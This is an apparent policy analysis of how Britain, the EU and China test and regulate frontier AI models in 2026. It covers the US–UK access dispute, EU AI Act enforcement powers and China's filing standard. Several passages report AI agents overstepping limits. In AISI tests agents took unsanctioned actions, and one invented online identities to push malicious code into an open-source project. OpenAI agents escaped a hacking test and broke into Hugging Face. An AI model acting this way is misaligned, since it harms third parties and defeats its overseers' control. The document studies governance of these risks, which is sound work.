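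AISI can sometimes test models with fewer restrictions than the public versions have. eWEEK reports that in tests on 25–28 July, AISI gave AI agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities. In 122 runs, it recorded 19 unsanctioned actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent invented online identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code into a real open-source project. Both models had already launched, so the findings could not affect their release.

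Even when AISI finds a problem in time, the developer decides what to do about it. During a House of Lords debate on 16 June, transcribed in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that AISI had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before launch. A peer then said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards, some of which could yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister did not address this claim. The claim is compatible with Anthropic's statement that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, since the workarounds could have been narrow. The peer wanted AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister replied that existing sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks.

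Early access is useful to Britain even without that power. After testing Anthropic's first Mythos model in April, AISI judged it a substantial advance in cyber offence. The government published that finding in its *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) about a week after Anthropic announced the model. Without AISI's tests, ministers would have had to rely on Anthropic's description or on whatever the US government chose to share.

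### The dispute of September and October

Officials put some of what followed on the record. The rest comes from people whom reporters did not name.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic launches Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI | Letter from AISI's director to a parliamentary committee |
| Early September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has already tested | The same letter |
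| Late September | Politico reports that the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American testing is complete | Unnamed sources, including an American official; an unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that Washington has dropped the request | Press report, with no immediate comment from Trump's representatives |
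| 12 October | Narayan says AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Public statement by the minister |

ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model AISI had not tested before release. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, that Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. By that account, Anthropic had not singled out AISI. The letter also mentioned the test of GPT-6 Astra, so at least one other American developer was still sharing its best model.

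Politico traced the request to the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. According to a Greek summary, enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, Politico's sources were a senior American official and another person who knew about the matter. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* carried Bloomberg's report that a British official had confirmed the story. Since the story relies on officials from both governments, it is fairly certain that the request was made. Its wording, its start date and whether it set a deadline for the American tests are less clear.

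It is also uncertain whether the request explains what happened to Mythos 5.1. Politico wrote that Anthropic appeared to have complied, but the company declined to comment. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to widen access to domestic and international partners. This suggests that Washington had some influence over who received the model, though the announcement did not mention AISI. According to ITPro, British officials gave the Financial Times another explanation, a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies.

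The senior American official told Politico that testing at home first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", Mint reported. Yet AISI had tested Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both could be true if the Americans had tested each model first and finished early enough to leave AISI some time. In that case, the change in September was that AISI no longer got its turn before the launch. Alternatively, the official may have been describing a recent policy as an old one.

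Reports of the reversal also went further than the confirmed facts. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* called the request a ban, and Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* said the Trump administration had blocked every testing body outside the United States. Narayan's statement was narrower. He named only one of the models, Gemini 4 Argon, which comes from Google, whereas Politico's report concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He announced that AISI's access had been restored, although ministers, as The Indian Express pointed out, had never confirmed that the institute had lost access more widely.

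The Telegraph attributed the change to Narayan's lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that he credited a recent summit with King Charles III, which brought together ministers and technology executives. Asked how long the access would last, he said a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

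### A conflict over who goes first

The senior official gave a security reason for the request, saying Washington wanted to examine the models and secure American systems before companies shared the models with partners. A model that is good at finding software flaws may find them in American government networks, and a government that tests it first can repair its own systems first. Each extra organisation with access also gives thieves another place to steal the model or the test results. These concerns justify a head start, but they are not enough on their own to justify excluding an ally until after the launch.

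The British government replied that the risks "do not stop at national borders and no country can tackle them alone". In the same week, the Australian prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI model had gained unauthorised access to files on a government website. Allied governments were therefore exposed to new American models even if their own testers had not seen them. A short American head start followed by a British test would have met the stated concerns of both the American and British governments.

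None of the reports suggests that the two countries disagreed about how dangerous a model was or how to test it. Their institutes had agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly and share access to them, according to the AI Security Institute. Two reviews can therefore conflict even if they use the same tests and standards, because one government insists on finishing before the other starts.

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without waiting for AISI to test it. When a reviewer cannot stop a release, a developer short of time can skip the review, so the likely result is a missed chance to find a flaw rather than the delay people usually fear from sequential reviews. If AISI had held a veto, Anthropic would have had to wait or keep the model out of Britain, and it was already keeping the model out of Britain.

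The dispute also showed how unequal home and host governments are. Washington could block AISI's review without changing British law or persuading any British official, because it could speak directly to the companies. Britain had no comparable way to interrupt testing at CAISI. Trump's executive order had left open whether developers could share models with allies during the American window. For at least part of September, the White House seems to have decided that allies should wait.

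### Pressure for a British law

The idea of giving AISI legal powers predates the dispute. In 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued in *Safety first?* that statutory powers should replace voluntary testing. In July 2025 a minister told Parliament that the government would introduce AI legislation, according to Parallel Parliament. By August 2026 the government had still not committed to mandatory testing, though Narayan declined to rule it out.

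In September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called the existing law "patchy and confused" and proposed AI-specific legislation, an independent oversight body and a statutory footing for AISI, according to an article on Mondaq. OpenAI also wanted AI-specific rules in place of Britain's sector-by-sector approach, with AISI at the centre. A company may reasonably prefer one expert reviewer to many regulators, but large developers can also afford to comply with rules that smaller rivals cannot. The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission said AI companies' lobbying in general could look like "moat digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

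Narayan promised in his October speech to "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the plans contained no new regulatory power, timetable or obligation on developers. A week later, on 19 October, the government tabled an AI amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill.

Descriptions of that amendment vary widely. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems and impose sanctions if they refused. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with the details left to secondary legislation. Jack Miller, in *Cyber security*, written after MPs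 debated the bill in late November, says the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, he said he might have to write to her.

If Miller is right about the trigger, the clause would do little for testing before release, because the government could use it only after something had gone wrong. It could still affect American developers. Smith explains that a developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model, so Britain could investigate foreign companies.

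The most detailed proposal came on 18 November in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee of MPs identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any statutory power to obtain models. It observed that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release or action when AISI and a company disagree about safety. It asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, a new regulator, separate from AISI, could pause high-risk training and delay or prohibit deployment. AISI would supply technical evidence, and ministers would decide which risks were acceptable.

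The government was still relying on persuasion at the start of December. After a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and said he would seek an international agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says Burnham "asked" AI companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

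### Whether a statute could secure access

A British law would work best against a developer that preferred not to cooperate. If testing by AISI were a condition of selling a model in Britain, a company that wanted British customers would have to agree to it. The law would also help a company facing an informal request from Washington, since it could reply that British law left it no choice. If the new regulator could delay a launch, a developer could no longer read AISI's findings and release the model unchanged, as the peer said Anthropic had done in June.

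The same law would probably not have given Britain access to Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic was offering it only to American organisations. A rule on training would not have helped either because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. Parliament can pass a law that claims worldwide reach, but Britain would still have only a host government's leverage to enforce it.

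A formal American ban would be even harder to overcome. Suppose the Commerce Department used its export powers again, this time to bar a developer from giving a new model to foreign testers, while British law required a test by AISI before sale. The developer would have to keep the model off the British market until one government changed its rule. AISI would still have nothing to test, and British users would lose a model they might have received under the voluntary system.

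Britain does not require developers to have frontier models tested, yet some releases there are already delayed. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain and 11% in the EU. She blames regulatory friction, but mandatory testing cannot explain the British figure.

Ministers have trusted more in bargaining power. Narayan told MPs in July that Britain should secure enough foreign chips, spread its purchases across suppliers and develop its own technology in selected areas, according to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said the government was not trying to spend large sums on a British frontier language model. In the Lords debate, Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute,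 argued that Britain could train a sovereign model for millions of pounds rather than billions. Such a model might reduce Britain's dependence on American services, but AISI would still need access to the American models that British businesses use and attackers might exploit.

The autumn Budget gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The Budget also funded a biosecurity initiative to which OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access. Another export-control order like the one in June could interrupt that access too.

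## The European Union's supervision of general-purpose models

The European Union already has the kind of legal powers that British MPs want for their own regulator. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, examine the model, have it withdrawn from the European market and fine the company. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives the Commission these powers, which it exercises through its AI Office. The Act does not require a developer to get permission before releasing a model.

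The European Union's rules for developers of general-purpose models applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate breaches or impose fines until August 2026 (Soares, 2026, *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). Developers of models that were on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

According to the European Commission, the rules apply to every provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. They are therefore mainly market-access rules. The EU is a host government for the American companies that build the most capable models, and a home government only for European developers such as Mistral in France.

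### From the training run to the launch

Developers of all general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build products on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU.

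Under Article 51, as published in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. For example, 10,000 chips that each sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second would pass that threshold in 29 days. A developer can do this calculation while planning the training run, but can't do the same for the classified benchmark in the American order.

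A model above the threshold is only presumed to pose systemic risks. Its developer can argue that the model's particular characteristics keep it from doing so, as Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, and it can change the threshold as technology improves. It must publish a list of the models in the class.

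Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the Commission after the model crosses the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The developer does not have to wait for a reply. It then has four further duties under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
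- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns these broad duties into procedures. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to the Arabic-language news site Arab48, while Meta refused to sign. If the developer of a systemic-risk model follows neither an approved code nor a European standard, Article 55 requires it to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

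The code's safety chapter requires two main documents. The first is a safety and security framework, which describes how the developer tests its models, how much risk it will accept and what it will do if a model exceeds that level. The framework must cover four dangers: loss of human control, harmful manipulation, offensive cyber capabilities, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The second is a model report, which applies the framework to one model and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable.

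The developer sends the model report to the AI Office by the time it launches the model. In some circumstances it can submit an interim report and finish the full one up to 15 business days later. The public could therefore use a model for three weeks before European officials see the complete case for its safety.

A company that signs the code promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it judges unacceptable, which is something like a condition on release. But the company itself makes that judgement, using criteria from its own framework, and the AI Office can challenge the result later.

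### Powers without a licence

The Commission's main powers come from the AI Act and from Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, a set of procedural rules that took effect in August 2026. The Act does not provide for the Commission to evaluate models before release, although *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that the Commission can do so.

| Provision | Power | Main condition |
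|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | The request states its legal basis, purpose and deadline |
| Article 92 | Evaluate a model, directly or through independent experts | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Commission is investigating systemic risk |
| Article 93 | Request compliance, safeguards, restriction, withdrawal or recall | The measure is "necessary and appropriate" |
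| Article 101 | Fine up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The developer broke the rules, or failed to cooperate, intentionally or negligently |
| Article 5(3) of the implementing regulation | Order urgent interim measures | There is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act |

Unlike a licensing system, the AI Act lets a model go on sale without prior official approval, though officials can intervene to stop it. The Commission therefore cannot delay a launch by working slowly, and the sequential waits in the fragmentation argument do not routinely arise in Europe.

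The power to order interim measures comes closest to a veto. The Commission can use it before opening formal proceedings, and the regulation expressly lists "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market" as one such measure. But the Commission needs to find at least an apparent breach, and a dangerous capability is not a breach in itself. A developer that had notified the Commission, tested the model properly and taken reasonable precautions would have a good defence.

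Article 93 lets the Commission request measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties, but oddly does not mention Article 55. The Commission can require safeguards against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern. It may still be able to restrict a model without that finding, because the clause on restriction and withdrawal has no such condition. A developer challenging such a restriction would probably argue that the Commission needed the finding first.

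In an evaluation, EU officials can demand more than CAISI or Britain's institute can. They can require source code, the model's weights and every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off logging that would show what they tested. A developer that refuses access risks a fine, which could be up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

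This power could conflict with American export controls, much as a British testing law could. If the US Commerce Department issued an order like the one in June for a model on sale in Europe, and the Commission then demanded the model's weights, which American export law covers most clearly, the developer could not obey both. It would have to obtain a licence or persuade the Commission to accept less access. Withdrawing from Europe might not cancel a demand already made. Neither government has put a developer in this position, but both have the legal means to do so.

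### How far the research exclusion reaches

Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market from its scope, and Article 3(63) excludes models used for those purposes from the definition of a general-purpose model, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes. A developer can therefore train a model and test it in a laboratory without meeting most of the Act's duties, but the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

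The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Act can cover a model that a company uses only internally, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. Recital 97 of the Act exempts other purely internal uses but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. That seems to cover a frontier model that engineers use to build its successor. However, a recital explains a law and cannot create a duty that the articles leave out. A company could argue that building a successor is development that Article 2(8) exempts.

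This uncertainty became a practical problem in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) cites OpenAI's finding that a research model it had never released played the broadest confirmed role. She argues that companies cannot assume the EU's rules exclude models they keep in-house.

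Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a more limited answer from a Commission official. The Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but it considers the Act applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that legal experts doubt this reading. The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission much either, because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and nobody planned the attack.

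The Commission's case is stronger where the model was already on sale. The developer then has continuing duties to reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, and an accident in its own laboratory could show that it had not met them. Under the official's reading, a model that the developer never offered to anyone would be covered only if it escaped, so the duty to take precautions would begin after the escape they were supposed to prevent.

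### Four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and 29 August was a Saturday.

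Mondaq describes two sets of requests. The first went to developers, including some with the most advanced models, and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after launch. The second went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a proper summary of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies also received requests. Much of the early enforcement therefore concerned copyright and transparency, which have little to do with whether a frontier model is safe to release.

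In October several news outlets, including Euronews in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The word "investigating" suggests more than the Commission had done. In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that enforcement always starts with requests for information and that the Commission could also open an investigation, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

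She also disclosed that the Commission had sent both companies further questions on 6 November, this time about specific incidents. The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, she said, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. It wanted to know how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked how the companies had changed their safety practices and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

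The November questions came 120 days after the attack on Hugging Face began, although the Commission had no enforcement powers for the first 24 of those days. By contrast, the US government had Fable 5 taken offline three days after its launch. The European procedure gives companies more protection. Before imposing a fine, for example, the Commission must set out preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. But a new model often overtakes the leading one in less time than the first exchange of letters took. Nothing public suggests that by early December the Commission had evaluated a model under Article 92, restricted one or fined a developer.

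Virkkunen said that companies must use outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 of the AI Act requires evaluation and adversarial testing, but the commitment to use independent evaluators is clearer in the code, which allows some exceptions. The AI Office could hold a signatory to that commitment more easily than it could impose outside testing on Meta, which has not signed.

The AI Office can draw on outside experts to make up for its own limited expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* describes a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser. The panel can issue a formal alert about a model, and the Commission can appoint its members as evaluators without an open call. When choosing experts, officials have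 to consider any contracts the candidates have had with AI developers in the past 12 months. This requirement protects independence but may exclude some of the people with the most experience testing frontier models.

Critics still doubt that the office can check what companies tell it. Uuk summarises an open letter from three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, supported by two members of the European Parliament. The organisations want the Commission to move from questions to evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also argue that the strictest duties depend on developers' own declarations, so the EU needs the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The organisations campaign for stricter rules, but Virkkunen's remarks about learning of incidents from the press support their point.

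### What the 2026 Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) because technical standards were late and the burden on companies was heavier than lawmakers had expected. The amendments extended some concessions for small firms to slightly larger ones, softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI and narrowed a definition that determines which AI systems count as high-risk.

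The largest change delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that help select job applicants. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the first group of these systems now has until December 2027 to comply. The Omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. That ban took effect on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

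Most of these changes concern AI systems, the finished products, rather than the general-purpose models inside them. The Commission's online edition of the Act, which marks every passage the Omnibus amended, shows no change to the systemic-risk threshold in Article 51 or to the powers in Articles 91, 92 and 93. Enforcement for general-purpose models began on the original date. A frontier developer got almost no relief as a model provider, though it might benefit if it also sold high-risk systems.

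### How European rules spread

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 and developed the idea in *The Brussels Effect* (2020). She argues that the EU can regulate companies around the world without negotiating a treaty, provided five conditions hold:

1. The EU market is too large for companies to give up.
2. The EU has the expertise and sanctions to enforce its rules.
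3. Its rules are stricter than those elsewhere.
4. The targets of the rules cannot escape by moving to another jurisdiction.
5. Companies cannot cheaply make one version for Europe and another for everyone else.

A chemical manufacturer, for example, may remove a substance that Europe bans and sell the new formula everywhere, because running two production lines would cost more. Scholars call this the de facto Brussels effect. It can happen without foreign governments acting, and it can reduce fragmentation because one product meets the rules of many countries.

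In the de jure effect, foreign lawmakers adopt rules like the EU's. Bradford links this to the de facto effect, since companies that already follow European rules have a reason to lobby for the same rules at home, where they would also bind competitors. But imitation can also increase fragmentation, because a second country that copies the AI Act adds a regulator with its own questions and deadlines, and later amendments in either place can make the two laws diverge. American state laws already share several duties with the European rules, whether or not their drafters copied them.

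Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, tentatively concluded that both effects were likely for parts of the AI Act. They thought large American technology firms with high-risk systems were the most likely to apply European rules worldwide. They analysed the Commission's 2021 draft, written before lawmakers added the chapter on general-purpose models. The Omnibus has since postponed the high-risk rules on which their forecast rested, while the general-purpose chapter took effect on time.

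In *The Brussels Side-Effect*, Almada and Radu (2024) objected instead that the Act takes the form of product-safety law, which is poorly suited to protecting fundamental rights. Other countries could adopt its procedures without the values that the EU hoped to spread. This could happen with frontier models if a government required a safety framework but left out the European concern with rights violations.

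### The five conditions applied to frontier models

The size of its market mostly favours the EU, which has about 450 million residents. The figures Smith cites on delayed releases imply that most models still arrive there on time. But while a chemical company that leaves Europe loses sales, an AI developer short of computing capacity may be able to use the same chips to serve customers elsewhere. As long as demand for computing power exceeds supply, staying out of Europe for a few months costs a developer less than the size of the market suggests.

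The Commission has strong sanctions but has not yet shown that it can evaluate a frontier model. That may matter less at first, because companies often comply before regulators enforce the rules. Many rewrote their privacy policies before regulators imposed the first large fine under the EU's data-protection law in 2019. But if the AI Office never tests what developers tell it, developers will have less incentive to do more than produce documents.

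European rules are stricter than American ones on some points, such as the range of models and risks they cover, and weaker on others. On release, the US government went further in practice with GPT-5.6 and Fable 5, so there is no strict European standard for other countries to adopt. Satisfying the AI Office also does not protect a developer from the Commerce Department.

Bradford's fourth condition holds for models offered to European customers, because a developer cannot avoid a market-access rule by training elsewhere. It can still avoid the rule by not offering the model in Europe, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos 5.1. It may also be able to profit from a model without selling it, by using it for research or to train a successor. The Commission's reading of Recital 97 therefore affects the Act's reach as well as accidents. If internal use falls outside the Act, developers can keep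 their most capable models outside EU supervision for as long as they use them only in-house.

The cost of making a separate European version of a model depends on when in development the two versions must diverge. Siegmann and Anderljung expected European rules to spread more readily when compliance required early changes, because companies would have to duplicate everything built afterwards. Training a second frontier model for one market would be extremely expensive, so a rule that affected the original training would probably change the model for everyone.

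Changes after training are much cheaper. Anthropic was already offering two versions of one model, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to two groups of customers. It could offer a European version in the same way, with extra filters for EU accounts. It would not have to check users' nationality, which it had difficulty doing in June, because European market rules generally depend on where a company offers a service rather than on who its users are.

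Open-weight models are harder to restrict by region through technical means, since anyone can copy the files across a border. Their developers can still set regional restrictions in the licence. Meta's terms for Llama 4, for example, withhold certain rights from people and companies based in the EU.

### Which duties travel

A company is likely to use the same safety framework across jurisdictions, because the framework describes how the company makes decisions, and it has little reason to run two decision processes for one model. The same reasoning applies to evaluation records. Security for the model's weights is also likely to be the same everywhere, since thieves could take them from the least protected copy. Incident reports need some adjustment for each country's deadlines, but they can draw on the same internal investigation.

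Anthropic and OpenAI both published safety frameworks in 2023, nearly two years before the code appeared, and the code's drafters built on what companies were already doing. The existence of these documents outside Europe therefore does not prove that the EU caused them, but the EU did make parts of the practice compulsory. A regulator with the power to impose fines can now question a signatory that ignores its own framework, and the signatory's American customers benefit from any discipline this creates.

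Access to model reports is also limited. Developers send them to the AI Office, and the code requires only a public summary, with sensitive material removed. Another government that wanted the full report would have to ask the developer, unless the two authorities had agreed on a form of evaluation summary they could share.

The EU's conditions on a model's release are less likely to apply in practice elsewhere. If the Commission restricted a model or had it withdrawn, the developer could keep selling it in the United States and Asia. The developer might withdraw the model everywhere if the Commission had found a flaw that alarmed other governments or customers, but it would be responding to the finding rather than the legal requirement. A published test result from Britain could have the same effect.

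Rules about what a model may do fall in between. The ban on non-consensual intimate images applies to AI systems, and a company could limit the necessary filters to European users, but few companies would want it known that they had left them off elsewhere. Legitimate customers lose almost nothing when such a filter works well. A cyber safeguard can disrupt legitimate work more, as the extra false alarms from Fable 5's new classifier show. If the Commission demanded a similar filter after an evaluation, the developer would have to choose between maintaining two versions and irritating programmers in countries that had not asked for it.

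## China's registration of public AI services

Many AI services in China must register with the government before public launch, which European law does not require. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system. Its tests mostly concern what a chatbot writes, especially about politics, while American and British testers focus on what a model could help someone do.

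The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set out the basic duties. The CAC and six other government bodies issued the Measures in July 2023, and they took effect that August. They built on older rules, and Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), an overview by a Chinese law firm, starts with the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which already required filings and security assessments from services that could influence public opinion.

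### The route to a public launch

The Measures cover anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. That includes companies that offer a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software use it. Only services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must register, but the phrase is vague enough to describe almost any general chatbot. *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (Sabio, 2026) lists even translation tools and coding assistants among the services that may be covered, though Sabio's firm, AppInChina, helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market and so benefits from a broad interpretation.

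Such a service reaches the public in three steps:

1. The provider assesses its own training data, model and safety measures, or hires an outside assessor to do so.
2. It submits the results through the local branch of the CAC and gives officials accounts and API access for tests of their own.
3. If the CAC accepts the filing, the provider can launch the service. The product must display the model's name and filing number.

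Chinese officials have not historically asked for a model's weights, according to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in *China's Mythos Moment*, a July 2026 ChinaTalk interview. A company needs a full filing if it developed or fine-tuned the model or runs its own copy, according to Sabio. An app that only calls a model already on file needs a simpler registration with the local office.

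The Measures are purely a market-access rule. They do not apply to companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a dangerous model and use it internally without filing. As the Measures are worded, a company that served only foreign customers would not have to file either. The European exclusion for research is narrower, because the Commission argues that some internal uses fall under the AI Act.

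Officials can warn or publicly criticize a provider that breaks the Measures, or order it to correct the problem, and in serious cases they can suspend the service. If the service comes from abroad, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which could include blocking it.

### What the standard measures

Providers test their models against *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China that has been in force since 1 November 2025. The "GB/T" in its official number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory, but its drafters wrote it to support the filing process. The drafters included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, DeepSeek and MiniMax, but no foreign AI developer.

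The standard names 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and nine concern discrimination. The rest cover commercial violations such as copyright infringement, violations of personal rights such as privacy, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The provider writes its own banks of test questions and must update them every month.

| Test | Smallest permitted question bank | Smallest permitted sample | Pass mark |
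|---|---|---|---|
| Safe content | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% figure is in the standard's main requirements. The two refusal rates are in an appendix of reference methods, so an assessor has somewhat more freedom to depart from them.

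One of the 31 risks is incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. The provider must write at least 50 questions for it, and an answer containing such incitement would count as a failure. The question bank as a whole must cover every language the service supports, so a model that gave acceptable answers only in Chinese could still fail.

A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question. The bank of questions the model is expected to answer must cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", as well as topics such as gender and health, and the model's answers must be acceptable.

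A model could meet the 90% pass mark while failing every question on three of the most political risks (subversion, harm to national security or the national image, and separatism), if it passed everything else. In a bank of 2,000 questions with the minimum of 50 on each of these risks, it would fail 150 and score 92.5%. But it would fail the refusal test. In a bank of 500 questions with the minimum of 20 on each of these risks, it would refuse only 88% of what it should. Larger banks would change these figures, but the refusal test is probably a bigger obstacle for a foreign developer than the 90% rule.

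### How many services have registered

MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reported 748 filed services at the end of 2025, including 446 from that year. The CAC accepted another 497 in the first ten months of 2026.

| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
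| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The June figures come from Sabio, the August figures from 第一财经's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the latest from *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). In September and October the CAC accepted 133 services, more than two a day. At that pace, officials are unlikely to be studying each model the way CAISI or Britain's institute studies a frontier release. Many of the services are presumably small, and one developer can file several.

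The Measures set no deadline for the CAC's decision, and the CAC's notices give totals without waiting times. Sheehan recalled that companies held back releases for three to six months in 2023, while regulators finished the rules and worked through the first approvals. He said those approvals were essentially licences then and have since become more like registration. Companies still spend many staff hours on the tests, mostly on political and social content. The 2023 delay is a poor guide to the wait today, but it is a rare case of a government's AI review holding up releases across a whole industry.

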